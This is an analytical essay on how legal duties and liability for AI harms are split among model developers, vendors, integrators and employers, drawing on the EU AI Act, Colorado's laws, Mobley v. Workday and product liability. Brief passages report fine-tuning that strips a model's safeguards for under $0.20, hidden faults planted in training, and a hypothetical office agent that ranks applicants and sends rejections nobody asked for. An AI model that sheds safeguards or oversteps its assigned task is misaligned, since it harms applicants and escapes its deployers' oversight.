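The US health department issued a rule under President Biden that requires developers of certified records software to give customers, such as hospitals, information about the AI tools they supply, including the tools' purpose, training data and test results. President Trump's withdrawal of Biden's executive order on AI did not repeal this rule, but in December 2025 the department proposed removing the AI disclosure requirements. Without them, hospitals would have to negotiate for the information, and the small hospitals that test least probably have the least bargaining power.

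Even in full, the rule would cover only part of what hospitals now use. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77 per cent of hospitals used generative AI in 2025. Of these, 85 per cent had tools from outside developers and 61 per cent had tools from their records vendor. The most common use was to write notes from recordings of consultations. A hospital cannot test such notes as it would a sepsis score, because there is no single number to compare with what happened to the patient.

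### Banks

Bank regulators have long expected banks to answer for models they buy. In *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7), issued in 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to apply the same principles to a vendor's model as to their own, with some adjustments because the vendor might keep its code and methods secret.

Under that guidance, a bank that bought a credit-scoring model was expected to ask the vendor for evidence of how the model worked, what it was for, how it had performed in tests and where it might fail. The bank was then expected to check the model on its own customers, record any changes it made, and keep comparing the model's predictions with results. If the model predicted that 2 per cent of a group of borrowers would default and 5 per cent did, the bank had to investigate, even if it could not see the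 code. It also needed enough in-house knowledge to cope if the vendor went out of business or stopped supporting the model.

This duty is more useful than New York's audit because it requires the deployer to test the model in its own use and to keep testing. If the code is secret, the deployer asks for evidence of performance instead. But the duty depends on things a small employer lacks. Large banks have specialists who check models independently of those who build or buy them, and supervisors who can inspect that work. Banks also learn whether borrowers repaid their loans, although, like employers, they learn little about the people they turned down.

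Even large banks cannot manage every risk from their suppliers. If many of them rely on the same few model and cloud companies, one failure could affect them all, and no bank can prevent that by checking its own models. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* reports that the UK was expected to designate major AI providers as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026. Designation would bring those suppliers partly under financial regulation and give them governance duties similar to those of the banks they serve.

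## Duties placed on vendors, integrators and companies that modify models

Vendors and integrators rarely face anything like a banking supervisor, although their decisions can matter as much to an applicant as the developer's or the employer's. The vendor of the screening product decided to use the model for ranking résumés, wrote the scoring instructions and set the default cut-off. If 30 of its 40 customers never change that default, the vendor has effectively chosen the cut-off for 30 employers. Because it did not train the model and does not reject anyone, it can still blame the developer for a biased model and the employer for an unfair rejection. The integrator also affects the results by choosing which data reach the model.

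Vendors, integrators and companies that modify models are hard to regulate because there are many of them and their work varies widely. One integrator may only connect two databases, while another fine-tunes the model and rewrites its instructions. A law that gives both the same duties will be too strict for the first or too lenient for the second.

### Duties that follow the role

The software industry prefers to match each company's duties to its role. *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, a position paper from the software trade association BSA, divides the chain into developers, integrators and deployers. Integrators include any company that puts another company's model into an application, as the screening vendor does. BSA argues that such a company knows what it changed but usually can't see directly how the model was trained or how customers use the product. It says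 that duties over things outside a company's control would be unworkable, and that the public is safer if each duty falls on the company best placed to deal with the risk. BSA compares this approach to privacy law, which distinguishes controllers, who decide how and why to process personal data, from processors, who follow a controller's instructions.

This approach is close to the control and knowledge tests and is a sensible place to start. Its main weakness is that it treats each company's knowledge as fixed, when the vendor could require customers to report their cut-offs and pass rates and so learn how they use its product. The paper also describes who tends to know what but doesn't list the duties that should follow, so it leaves unclear who must test for the effect of career gaps. The comparison with privacy law is also imprecise, because the vendor does more than follow instructions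 when it decides how to score a résumé.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) raise a broader objection to the EU's AI Act in *Regulating AI Agents*. They argue that assigning duties by role assumes clear boundaries between companies, and that making providers disclose information does not solve the problem of responsibility split among many parties. This objection applies equally to BSA's scheme.

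### When a company becomes the provider

The AI Act also assigns duties by role, but a company's role can change with what it does. Under the amended text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page, a distributor, importer, deployer or other company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

1. puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in use;
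2. makes a *substantial modification* to such a system, which remains high-risk;
3. changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, such as a general chatbot, so that it becomes high-risk.

The company then takes on all the provider's duties, including a *conformity assessment*, which checks the system against the Act's requirements.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that a modification is substantial if it was not foreseen in the original assessment and either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. A substantially modified system needs a new assessment, but under EU guidance on product rules, companies need not repeat tests on aspects the change does not affect.

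The original provider is no longer the provider of that system but still has to help the new provider. Under a list of duties that lawmakers added in 2026, it must supply adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing.

The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company could do this with a sentence in its terms of use. An employer that ignored the sentence would have all the duties of a provider but no right to the chatbot company's help. The opt-out protects companies that never intended their systems to be used for hiring, but it also lets them withhold information from the employers most likely to need it.

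A separate rule requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each company that supplies a model, tool or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Trade secrets remain protected, so the provider and supplier may still disagree about how much the supplier must reveal.

The screening product can trigger the rule in three ways.

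An integrator that sells a vendor's product under its own brand becomes the provider, even if it hasn't changed any of the code. The two companies can agree in their contract that the vendor will keep doing the provider's work, which makes sense because the vendor knows the product better.

**A wider use.** Schnurr imagines a retailer that buys a product assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its personnel department starts using the product to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. The retailer has probably made a substantial modification and become the provider. Smaller changes are harder to classify:

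| Change | Reason it might be substantial | Reason it might not be |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer uses the product for all its vacancies | It affects a broader group of people | The data and functions are the same |
| The retailer retrains it on the past year's applications | Accuracy may shift between groups | The original assessment may have planned for retraining |
| The retailer changes the scoring weights or the cut-off | Different people reach the shortlist | The vendor supplied the controls for doing so |
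| The vendor replaces the underlying model | Accuracy may change considerably | The original assessment may have anticipated it |

The answers depend heavily on the vendor's original assessment. If the vendor tested cut-offs from 40 to 80 and documented the results, an employer that moves from 70 to 60 is probably still a deployer. If the vendor tested only 70, the same move might make the employer a provider. Schnurr points out that vendors therefore have a strategic choice. A broad assessment costs the vendor more, while a narrow one leaves more work to its customers. Small employers may not notice the difference when they buy the product.

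In the third case, a company licenses a general chatbot system and writes a prompt that takes a job description and a batch of CVs and returns a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the chatbot's purpose, even though it hasn't changed the chatbot itself.

The outcome is less clear if recruiters rank candidates themselves but use the company's general assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills. Schnurr worries that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the companies that supported or contributed to the series his paper belongs to, and companies like them would probably share this worry. The worry is still fair, because few employers could carry out a conformity assessment for every use of a chatbot. But a summary that leaves out the reason for a career gap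 can harm an applicant as much as a low score. It might be reasonable to apply the rule only when the assistant compares or ranks people, which would exclude most summaries.

### The one-third rule for modified models

Article 25 concerns AI systems. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act does not specify who is responsible when a company modifies a general-purpose model. The European Commission (2025) addressed this in guidelines published that July. According to the law firm Freshfields, a modifier becomes the provider of a general-purpose model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

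The European Commission's *General FAQ* page says that this will happen only in exceptional circumstances. Even then, the modifier must document only the modification.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 50 trillion *tokens*, the word fragments that language models process. A common approximation is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, which gives:

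6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> = 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

The threshold for a modifier is then 10<sup>25</sup>. If the screening vendor fine-tunes the model once on 100,000 old applications of 1,000 tokens each, it uses:

6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 10<sup>8</sup> = 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations

The vendor would have to use about 167,000 times as much training compute to become the model's provider. If it neither knew nor could estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the guidelines would set the threshold for a model with systemic risk at a third of 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations. The vendor would still need more than 55,000 times as much compute to reach that threshold.

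A small amount of training can change a model's behaviour a great deal. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed many of the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. That model is now old, but the experiment shows why the amount of computing used in a modification is a poor measure of how much the modification matters.

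The rule leaves a smaller gap in hiring than one would expect from the numbers, because the vendor is the provider of a high-risk system however little it fine-tunes the model. The gap is wider for modified models that are not part of a high-risk system. Someone could remove a model's safeguards against cyberattacks and publish the result while staying far below the threshold.

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) consider how to close such gaps in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*. Governments could regulate modifiers directly, but such rules could be hard to enforce and could stifle innovation. They could require the original developer to reduce the risks of modification, for instance by restricting the changes customers can make. They could also issue voluntary guidance or clarify how liability law applies to modifiers. Williams and colleagues expect that rules for original developers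 will be necessary, and that rules for modifiers may also be justified where modifiers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

This seems right for models that run on the developer's own computers, where the developer can refuse a dangerous fine-tuning job. It works less well once the weights are public, and a duty based on behaviour might then be better than one based on computing. For example, the duty could require anyone who publishes a modified version of a highly capable model to repeat the developer's main safety tests and report what changed. That would cost much less than the full set of provider duties, although people who remove safeguards on purpose would be the least likely to comply.

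### Mobley v. Workday

Europe's rules for recruitment are still a year away, but a US court is already considering whether a screening vendor can be liable for discrimination. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1.50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In February 2023, he sued Workday but none of the employers (Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*).

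The federal laws on job discrimination mainly bind employers, but they define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Mobley argued that employers had handed part of their hiring to Workday and that this made it their agent. Workday replied that it was a software vendor and that the laws did not cover it.

Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the agency claim proceed in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (July 2024). At that stage she had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true. If they were, employers had delegated a traditional hiring function to Workday, because its software recommended some candidates and rejected others. She contrasted this with an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's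 agent, because the spreadsheet plays no part in deciding whom to hire.

She also tested Workday's argument with a hypothetical vendor that secretly builds a tool to screen out graduates of historically black colleges. Employers who used the tool unknowingly would not have discriminated intentionally, so if the vendor could not be liable as an agent, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

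Judge Lin dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday was an employment agency, because Workday screens candidates and does not find them. She also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but allowed his claims of *disparate impact* to proceed. These concern practices that disproportionately harm a protected group, regardless of intent.

The agency theory is awkward because an agent normally works under the control of the party it acts for, but an employer cannot inspect Workday's scoring rules. Judge Lin also cited the lack of tight customer control as a reason to hold the vendor liable separately. Chang answers that control in agency law means the right to control, even if nobody uses it. Employers can still override a rejection, reconfigure the software or cancel the contract. This reading is plausible, though employers seem to have little control in practice when rejections go out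 in the middle of the night.

In May 2025, the court let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the bar for this step as low. The case could still become very large, since Chang puts the number of applications in the relevant period at about 1.1 billion.

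Workday argued in January 2026 that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, and HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts have taken that view. Judge Lin disagreed. In a ruling reported on 6 July, she refused to let Workday appeal the question immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* case page. In June she had also let claims under California law proceed, including those of applicants from other states, because the plaintiffs say Workday designed and ran the tools from its California headquarters.

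The June ruling also let one plaintiff pursue a claim much like the career-gap example. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains that the plaintiff, who has asthma and has survived cancer, says the software can infer a disability from gaps in employment or patterns of medical leave. In its motion, Workday objected that the plaintiff had added the claim without permission, but it did not dispute that the allegation was sufficient.

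No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates, and as of late 2026 the main legal question had not reached the appeals court. If courts uphold the agency theory, the screening vendor in the example would probably be an agent, and an integrator that only connects databases probably would not. The developer is harder to classify, because its model produces the score but the employer may not know the developer's name.

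The theory could also change how vendors design their products. A vendor that wants to look like a spreadsheet maker could ask each employer to set its own scoring criteria. That would give the employer more control, but it could leave a small firm with choices it doesn't understand.

Law360 reports that in the same case, on 1 June 2026, the court allowed Workday to withhold its bias-testing data because attorney-client privilege protected it. Privilege may encourage vendors to test honestly, because their lawyers can see bad results without handing them to an opponent. But it also lets a vendor withhold what it knows about how its product treats older applicants from the applicants who sue it.

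### Open-weight models

Some vendors will build on a model whose developer is in another country and has no contract with them. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese open-weight models. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026), the report attributes this to the models' low cost, good performance and ease of customisation. It calls the trend a security risk and warns that removing the models later would take years.

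Developers are poorly suited to continuing duties in this situation. The AI Act applies to foreign developers that put models on the EU market, but a regulator may struggle to collect a fine from a company with no European office. An order to withdraw a model would stop new official downloads, but existing copies would keep running and the developer cannot repair them.

A vendor that downloads the model is easier to reach and has more control than one that rents access. It can keep the same version for years, so an update it never heard about will not change its scores. It can also retrain the model and test it as often as it likes. These are good reasons to give it more duties, but a start-up with 12 staff may be unable to detect a hidden fault that the developer introduced in training, whether by accident or on purpose.

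Article 25 does little to help such a vendor. Its rule on written agreements exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. A European vendor that builds a high-risk product on a free Chinese model therefore seems to need a written agreement with a developer it has never contacted. The model's licence might count as one, but a standard licence is unlikely to include a commitment to provide technical help.

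The House chairs recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models as alternatives. A purchasing rule like this binds the companies that use the model, so it does not depend on enforcement abroad. It addresses national security and would not help an applicant whom a private employer rejects. An American open-weight model could penalise career gaps as heavily as a Chinese one.

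### Agents built from several suppliers' parts

An *AI agent* can take a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision, often using tools from several companies. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that such agents undermine the AI Act's assumption that a system's risks stay fairly stable after deployment. They cite an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish.

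Agents also make it harder to say who chose a high-risk purpose. Suppose an employer gives a general office agent access to the company's email. The agent software comes from one company, the model from another and the document reader from a third. If a manager tells the agent to fill a vacancy in accounts, the employer has arguably changed the agent's purpose and become the provider of a recruitment system. But if the manager only asks it to clear the inbox, and the agent ranks 80 applicants and sends 70 rejections, nobody has decided to use it for recruitment. Schnurr concludes that Article 25 is poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour.

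In 2026 the Commission consulted on draft guidelines on high-risk systems. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, they would extend high-risk classification to connected and agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. The rules would then cover the office agent when it screens applicants, but it would still be unclear which company is the provider.

The company that assembles the agent and gives it permissions is usually best placed to take on these duties. This may be the integrator or the employer itself. It can block the agent's access to the recruitment inbox, keep a record of each step and require a person to approve every rejection. The model developer and the maker of the document reader cannot do any of these things for a particular customer.

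The assembler also needs to know when a component changes. In Schnurr's example, a hospital connects AI systems from different vendors. One rates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses the rating to decide how closely to monitor them afterwards. The first vendor then recalibrates its system on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. If it now rates 12 per cent of patients as high-risk instead of 20 per cent, the monitoring system will relax its alarm thresholds for eight patients in every 100, although its own vendor has changed nothing and may never have tested it with the new ratings.

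The update is probably not a substantial modification if the first vendor planned for it in the original assessment, so neither vendor would need a new assessment. The two vendors may have no contract with each other, and perhaps only the hospital knows that one system feeds the other. A useful rule would require vendors to warn customers before such an update, and require the hospital, or the integrator it pays to maintain the connection, to retest the monitoring system before accepting the update.

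## Contracts and liability after harm

Even without a rule about updates, a hospital can require each vendor by contract to give notice of them and to pay if a missed notice leads to a patient's injury. Companies along the value chain make many such promises, which largely determine who bears a loss. But these promises normally bind only the companies that sign them. An injured patient or a rejected applicant has to rely on liability law and find a company that is both legally responsible and able to pay.

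### How contracts move risk

Most of the bargaining concerns four kinds of clause:

- A *warranty* is a promise about the product, for instance that it will perform as documented. Developers commonly disclaim warranties and supply a general-purpose model "as is".
- A *use restriction* forbids certain uses. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025, for example, prohibit customers from automating high-stakes employment decisions without human review.
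- A *liability cap* limits what one company can recover from the other, often to the fees of the past 12 months.
- An *indemnity* is a promise to cover another company's losses, such as damages it owes to someone outside the contract.

The vendor of the screening product, a start-up with 12 staff, signs one contract with the developer and another with each employer. Suppose it pays the developer 24,000 a year. The developer's standard terms disclaim all warranties and cap its liability at a year's fees, and the vendor is too small to change them. A large employer's standard terms require the vendor to warrant that the product complies with discrimination law and to indemnify the employer without limit. If the vendor refuses, the employer buys from a competitor.

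An applicant then wins 400,000 from the employer because the model marks down applicants with career gaps. The vendor has to reimburse the employer in full but can recover at most 24,000 from the developer, even if the fault lay entirely in the model. If five of the vendor's 40 customers lose similar cases, the vendor owes 2 million and may still recover only 24,000, because a cap usually covers all claims together. The vendor may recover nothing if its product breached the developer's use restriction by sending out rejections without human review.

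By then the vendor is probably bankrupt and can honor its indemnities only as far as its insurance and remaining assets allow, so the employers bear most of the loss after all. They may also have taken less care, since an employer that expects the vendor to pay has less reason to read the applications below the cut-off.

Indemnities work better when the company offering them controls the risk. Several large developers indemnify business customers against some copyright claims, which makes sense because customers cannot check the training data. Covering discrimination claims would be much riskier for a developer, because those claims would depend partly on cut-offs that other companies choose.

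### Colorado's 2024 act

Rice's *SB 189* compares two quite different ways that Colorado's legislature has tried to divide duties between these companies. The Colorado AI Act of 2024 would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Developers would have had to document possible biases and report any discrimination they discovered to the state's attorney general. Deployers would have needed a risk management policy and an annual impact assessment, although the act exempted some employers with 50 or fewer staff from part of this work.

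Both the screening product's vendor and the larger employers would have had good reason to check whether it penalized career gaps, at least if the penalty fell harder on a protected group such as women, but none of them ever had to. Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations about what he called a "complex compliance regime", and in 2025 legislators failed to agree on changes but postponed the act to June 2026.

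On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block Colorado's 2024 AI Act. xAI argued that the act compelled speech, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague and violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Five weeks after xAI sued, Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189, which repealed the act before it took effect. Companies never had to produce the impact assessments it required, so Colorado offers no evidence on whether that requirement would have worked.

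### What Colorado requires from 2027

Colorado's new law drops the duty of care, the risk management policies and the impact assessments, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains. The remaining duties are mostly about disclosure. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies them from 1 January 2027 to software that "materially influences" important decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. To meet that standard, the software's output must be more than a minimal factor in the decision and must affect the outcome. An employer that gives a score the same weight as references would fall outside New York City's hiring law but probably not Colorado's.

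A developer must tell deployers about:

- the product's intended uses and known harmful uses;
- the categories of training data, as far as it knows them;
- the product's known limitations;
- how to monitor the product and review its results;
- updates likely to have a material effect on its results.

A deployer must notify people that it uses the software. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, it must explain what part the software played in the decision and how to ask for more information, including the product's name, version and developer. The person can ask to correct inaccurate data and to have a human reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

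A rejected applicant could have a date corrected if the integrator's software misread it. But if the model lowered their score because of a real career gap, they could not demand a new score, because the right to correction excludes predictions and scores. They could ask for a human review, and the reviewer must not simply default to the software's output.

The law does not require anyone to test for the penalty. Vendors have to disclose *known* limitations, so a vendor that has never looked for the penalty has nothing to disclose. Enforcement may also be weak. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 companies will usually have 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can act. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need the equivalent of 0.4 additional full-time employees.

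The law's definition of a developer covers the screening vendor. It covers the company that trained the model only if that company designed, marketed, configured or contracted the model for such a product, or did something similar. Even then, the company is exempt if someone else built the model into the product without its "actual knowledge". This gives model companies a reason not to ask what their customers are building, whereas Cobbe and colleagues want suppliers to find out.

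### How Colorado divides fault

In lawsuits under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, the new law also allocates fault among deployers and developers "based on their relative fault." A developer is not liable if the deployer used the product in a way that the developer had not "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for." The deployer remains liable for its own actions.

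A contract cannot undo this division. A clause that would indemnify a company for its own part in unlawful discrimination is "contrary to public policy and void". If a court found that the employer's high cut-off caused half of the 400,000 loss, the employer could not recover that 200,000 through the vendor's unlimited indemnity. This reduces the vendor's burden and gives the employer a reason to check its own conduct. Both can still buy insurance, and a developer that has made the required disclosures can still ask for indemnity against unintended uses.

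The vendor's position towards the model developer is less clear. The ban covers contracts between developers and deployers, and contracts for the use of such software in important decisions. A standard agreement for access to a general-purpose model may not fall into either category. The law also does not restrict most other commercial terms, so the developer's cap of 24,000 would probably remain enforceable. The vendor would then be protected from its customers' demands but not from the developer's disclaimers.

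### The draft rules and xAI's lawsuit

The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. The first draft, published on 11 August 2026, would extend obligations to "midstream developers", according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). The term presumably refers to companies between the original developer and the deployer, and its definition in the final rules could determine whether an integrator has duties.

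A revised draft followed on 6 October. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) sets out the objections of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation. The draft presumes that software influenced a decision if the person deciding had reviewed the software's output and the decision was consistent with it. The Chamber objects that this would apply to a recruiter who reached the same conclusion independently. That can happen, but the employer could rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review. Without the presumption, Colorado could end up like New York City, where employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies.

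The Chamber has a better case on data sources. The draft would require deployers to name the sources of personal data, and it presumes that they know which sources their vendors used. This would push employers to look beyond the accountability horizon, but a firm with one personnel manager may be unable to make a vendor answer. The presumption is also hard to reconcile with the statute, which requires deployers to pass on such details only to the extent developers supply them. Placing the duty on the vendor would be more direct.

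In *A view from DC* on 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still expected the law to take effect on 1 January, but the attorney general may be unable to enforce it then. In April, the court in xAI's case approved a pause in enforcement that also covers any replacement law passed in the same session. Under the order, as quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, the attorney general cannot act on violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues.

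The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) set xAI's deadline for that request at 28 days after "final adoption of rulemaking", which seems to mean the attorney general's rules. Davis Wright Tremaine instead counted the 28 days from Polis's signing of the new law and put the deadline at 11 June 2026. If the attorney general adopts the rules on 1 January, xAI will have until 29 January to file, and the court will then need time to decide. xAI may also need to rewrite its arguments, because they target a duty of care that no longer exists.

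### When one company cannot pay

Suppose a court awards an applicant damages of 900,000 and assigns 20 per cent of the fault to the developer, 30 per cent to the vendor and 50 per cent to the employer. The vendor is bankrupt and has no insurance. The amount the applicant receives depends on whether each company owes only its own share (several liability) or can be made to pay the whole sum (joint and several liability).

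| | Share of fault | Pays under several liability | Pays under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 20% | 180,000 | 257,143 |
| Vendor | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Employer | 50% | 450,000 | 642,857 |
| Applicant receives | | 630,000 | 900,000 |

Under joint and several liability, the applicant can collect the full 900,000 from either solvent company, which can then claim a contribution from the other. The last column assumes that the two companies divide the vendor's unpaid share of 270,000 in proportion to their own fault, so the developer pays two-sevenths and the employer five-sevenths.

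Joint liability seems fairer to the applicant, who did nothing wrong. The developer chose to sell to the vendor and the employer chose to buy from it, so both could have asked whether the vendor was insured, while the applicant could not. But the rule can be harsh on a company with a small share of the fault. If the employer went bankrupt too, the developer would owe 900,000 even though it bore only 20 per cent of the fault. A developer that feared this might stop selling to start-ups.

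Some US states compromise by making only defendants above a certain share of fault jointly liable. With a threshold of 40 per cent, the employer could have to pay everything, while the developer would owe at most 180,000. Another solution is to require vendors to carry insurance. A policy that covered the vendor's 270,000 would give the applicant the full amount under either rule, and the insurer would have a reason to ask how the vendor tests its product.

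Colorado's new law keeps joint liability where existing law allows it but does not create any. Under the state's general rule for injuries, in place since 1986, each defendant pays only its own share of the damages, though courts might not apply this rule to every discrimination claim.

The law's definition of a developer could reduce the applicant's payment further. If the model company falls outside it, a court might divide all the fault between the vendor and the employer. If the court kept their 30 to 50 ratio, the employer's share would be 62.5 per cent, or 562,500. With the vendor bankrupt and several liability, the applicant would receive only that share, which is 67,500 less than the amount in the table.

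### Product liability in the European Union

The EU has chosen joint liability for defective products, including software. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Injured people have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury, but they do not have to prove negligence.

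Suppose a hospital buys an assistant that answers questions about drug dosage, and a wrong answer injures a patient. The patient could claim against the assistant's vendor and, if the underlying model was at fault, against the model developer as the maker of a defective component. Either could have to pay the full amount, and neither could use a contract to limit what it owes the patient. The developer would have a defence if the defect came from the assistant's design or the vendor's instructions. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can claim against its importer or authorised representative.

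The directive also makes claims easier to prove. Once a patient has presented a plausible claim, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume it, provided the patient shows that it is likely. A manufacturer also remains responsible for defects that arise from updates under its control, which matters for models that change after a customer has tested them.

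These rules would not help the rejected applicant. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. Neither discrimination nor lost income from a job the applicant never got is enough on its own for a claim. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for the product.

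A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have helped applicants more by making it easier to sue under national laws that require proof of fault. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

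The loss is smaller for hiring, because EU discrimination law already shifts the burden of proof once an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination. But the applicant still has to find those facts, and the claim would normally be against the employer, not the vendor or developer.

### Component makers in US courts

American courts are more protective of companies that supply parts. Under the *component-parts doctrine*, the supplier of a sound component is generally not liable when another company builds it into a defective product. The two main exceptions are when the component itself was defective and caused the harm, and when the supplier substantially participated in integrating it into the product and the integration created the defect.

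A case about jaw implants shows how victims can be left unpaid. Vitek made the implants with Teflon from the chemical company DuPont. Many of the implants failed and injured patients, and Vitek went bankrupt. Patients sued DuPont, but in 1996 a federal appeals court ruled that DuPont was not liable, because Teflon was safe for many uses and DuPont had not designed the implants. This reasoning makes sense for a raw material with thousands of uses, since its supplier cannot study them all. The developer of a general-purpose model could make much the same argument about a screening product built on it.

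This comparison, like the one with telephone makers, is inexact because a developer that runs its own model keeps some control after release. Even so, the doctrine gives the developer a reason to avoid working closely with customers. If its engineers helped the vendor write scoring instructions and test them on résumés, their help would make the product safer, but it would also be evidence of substantial participation.

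The doctrine came up in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about AI. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. She sued Google, Character Technologies, and its founders, who had previously worked at Google. She alleged that Google had contributed to the technology and helped integrate its models into the app.

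In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed. She also allowed the claim that Google was liable as a component maker, because the complaint plausibly alleged that Google had substantially participated in the integration.

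The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. Google's ties to Character Technologies were also unusually close, and a developer that sells standard access to thousands of vendors would be much harder to hold liable.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. This would stop an airline from claiming, as Air Canada did, that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or blame other companies. In the 900,000 example, AB 316 would prevent all three companies from blaming the model, but it would not change their shares.

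### Whether markets and existing law are enough

Some people argue that companies and courts can divide responsibility without new legal duties. They say that buyers prefer reliable products, insurers charge more for dangerous ones, and companies negotiate until each task goes to whichever can do it most cheaply. When this fails, existing law compensates the victim. Tsoy's model partly supports this argument, because shifting liability from one company to another made no difference in the model as long as the companies could bargain freely and pay.

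Existing law can address AI harms without a special AI statute, as it did with Air Canada's chatbot and iTutorGroup's age filter. States can also use existing law against developers. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and had misled the public about safety. New duties also have costs, and the Chamber complains with some justification that Colorado has not estimated the cost of its rules.

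The most serious obstacle for the rejected applicant is proof. Suppose a flaw in the screening product costs 1,000 applicants 5,000 each, or 5 million in total. If one in 100 discovers the cause and wins in court, the companies pay 50,000. A fix that costs 200,000 would be well worth it for society, but the companies would spend four times what they saved. Blycha and colleagues expect evidence to be even harder to trace when AI agents from several organisations act together. They have an interest in presenting the problem as serious, because they propose a technical system for registering agents and recording who is responsible for them. Still, finding the right defendant is a real difficulty.

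A collective action can help by combining claims too small to bring separately, but it is slow. Mobley's case against Workday has not reached a verdict after more than three and a half years. A vendor might replace its underlying model several times in that period. Damages could still compensate people for past rejections, but they would come too late to protect the applicants the software screened in the meantime.

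Insolvency leaves victims unpaid. It also creates the judgment-proof problem, in which a vendor with assets of 100,000 loses the same amount whether it causes harm worth 200,000 or 2 million. Customers could require vendors to carry insurance, but an employer has little reason to pay to protect job applicants if it does not expect them to sue.

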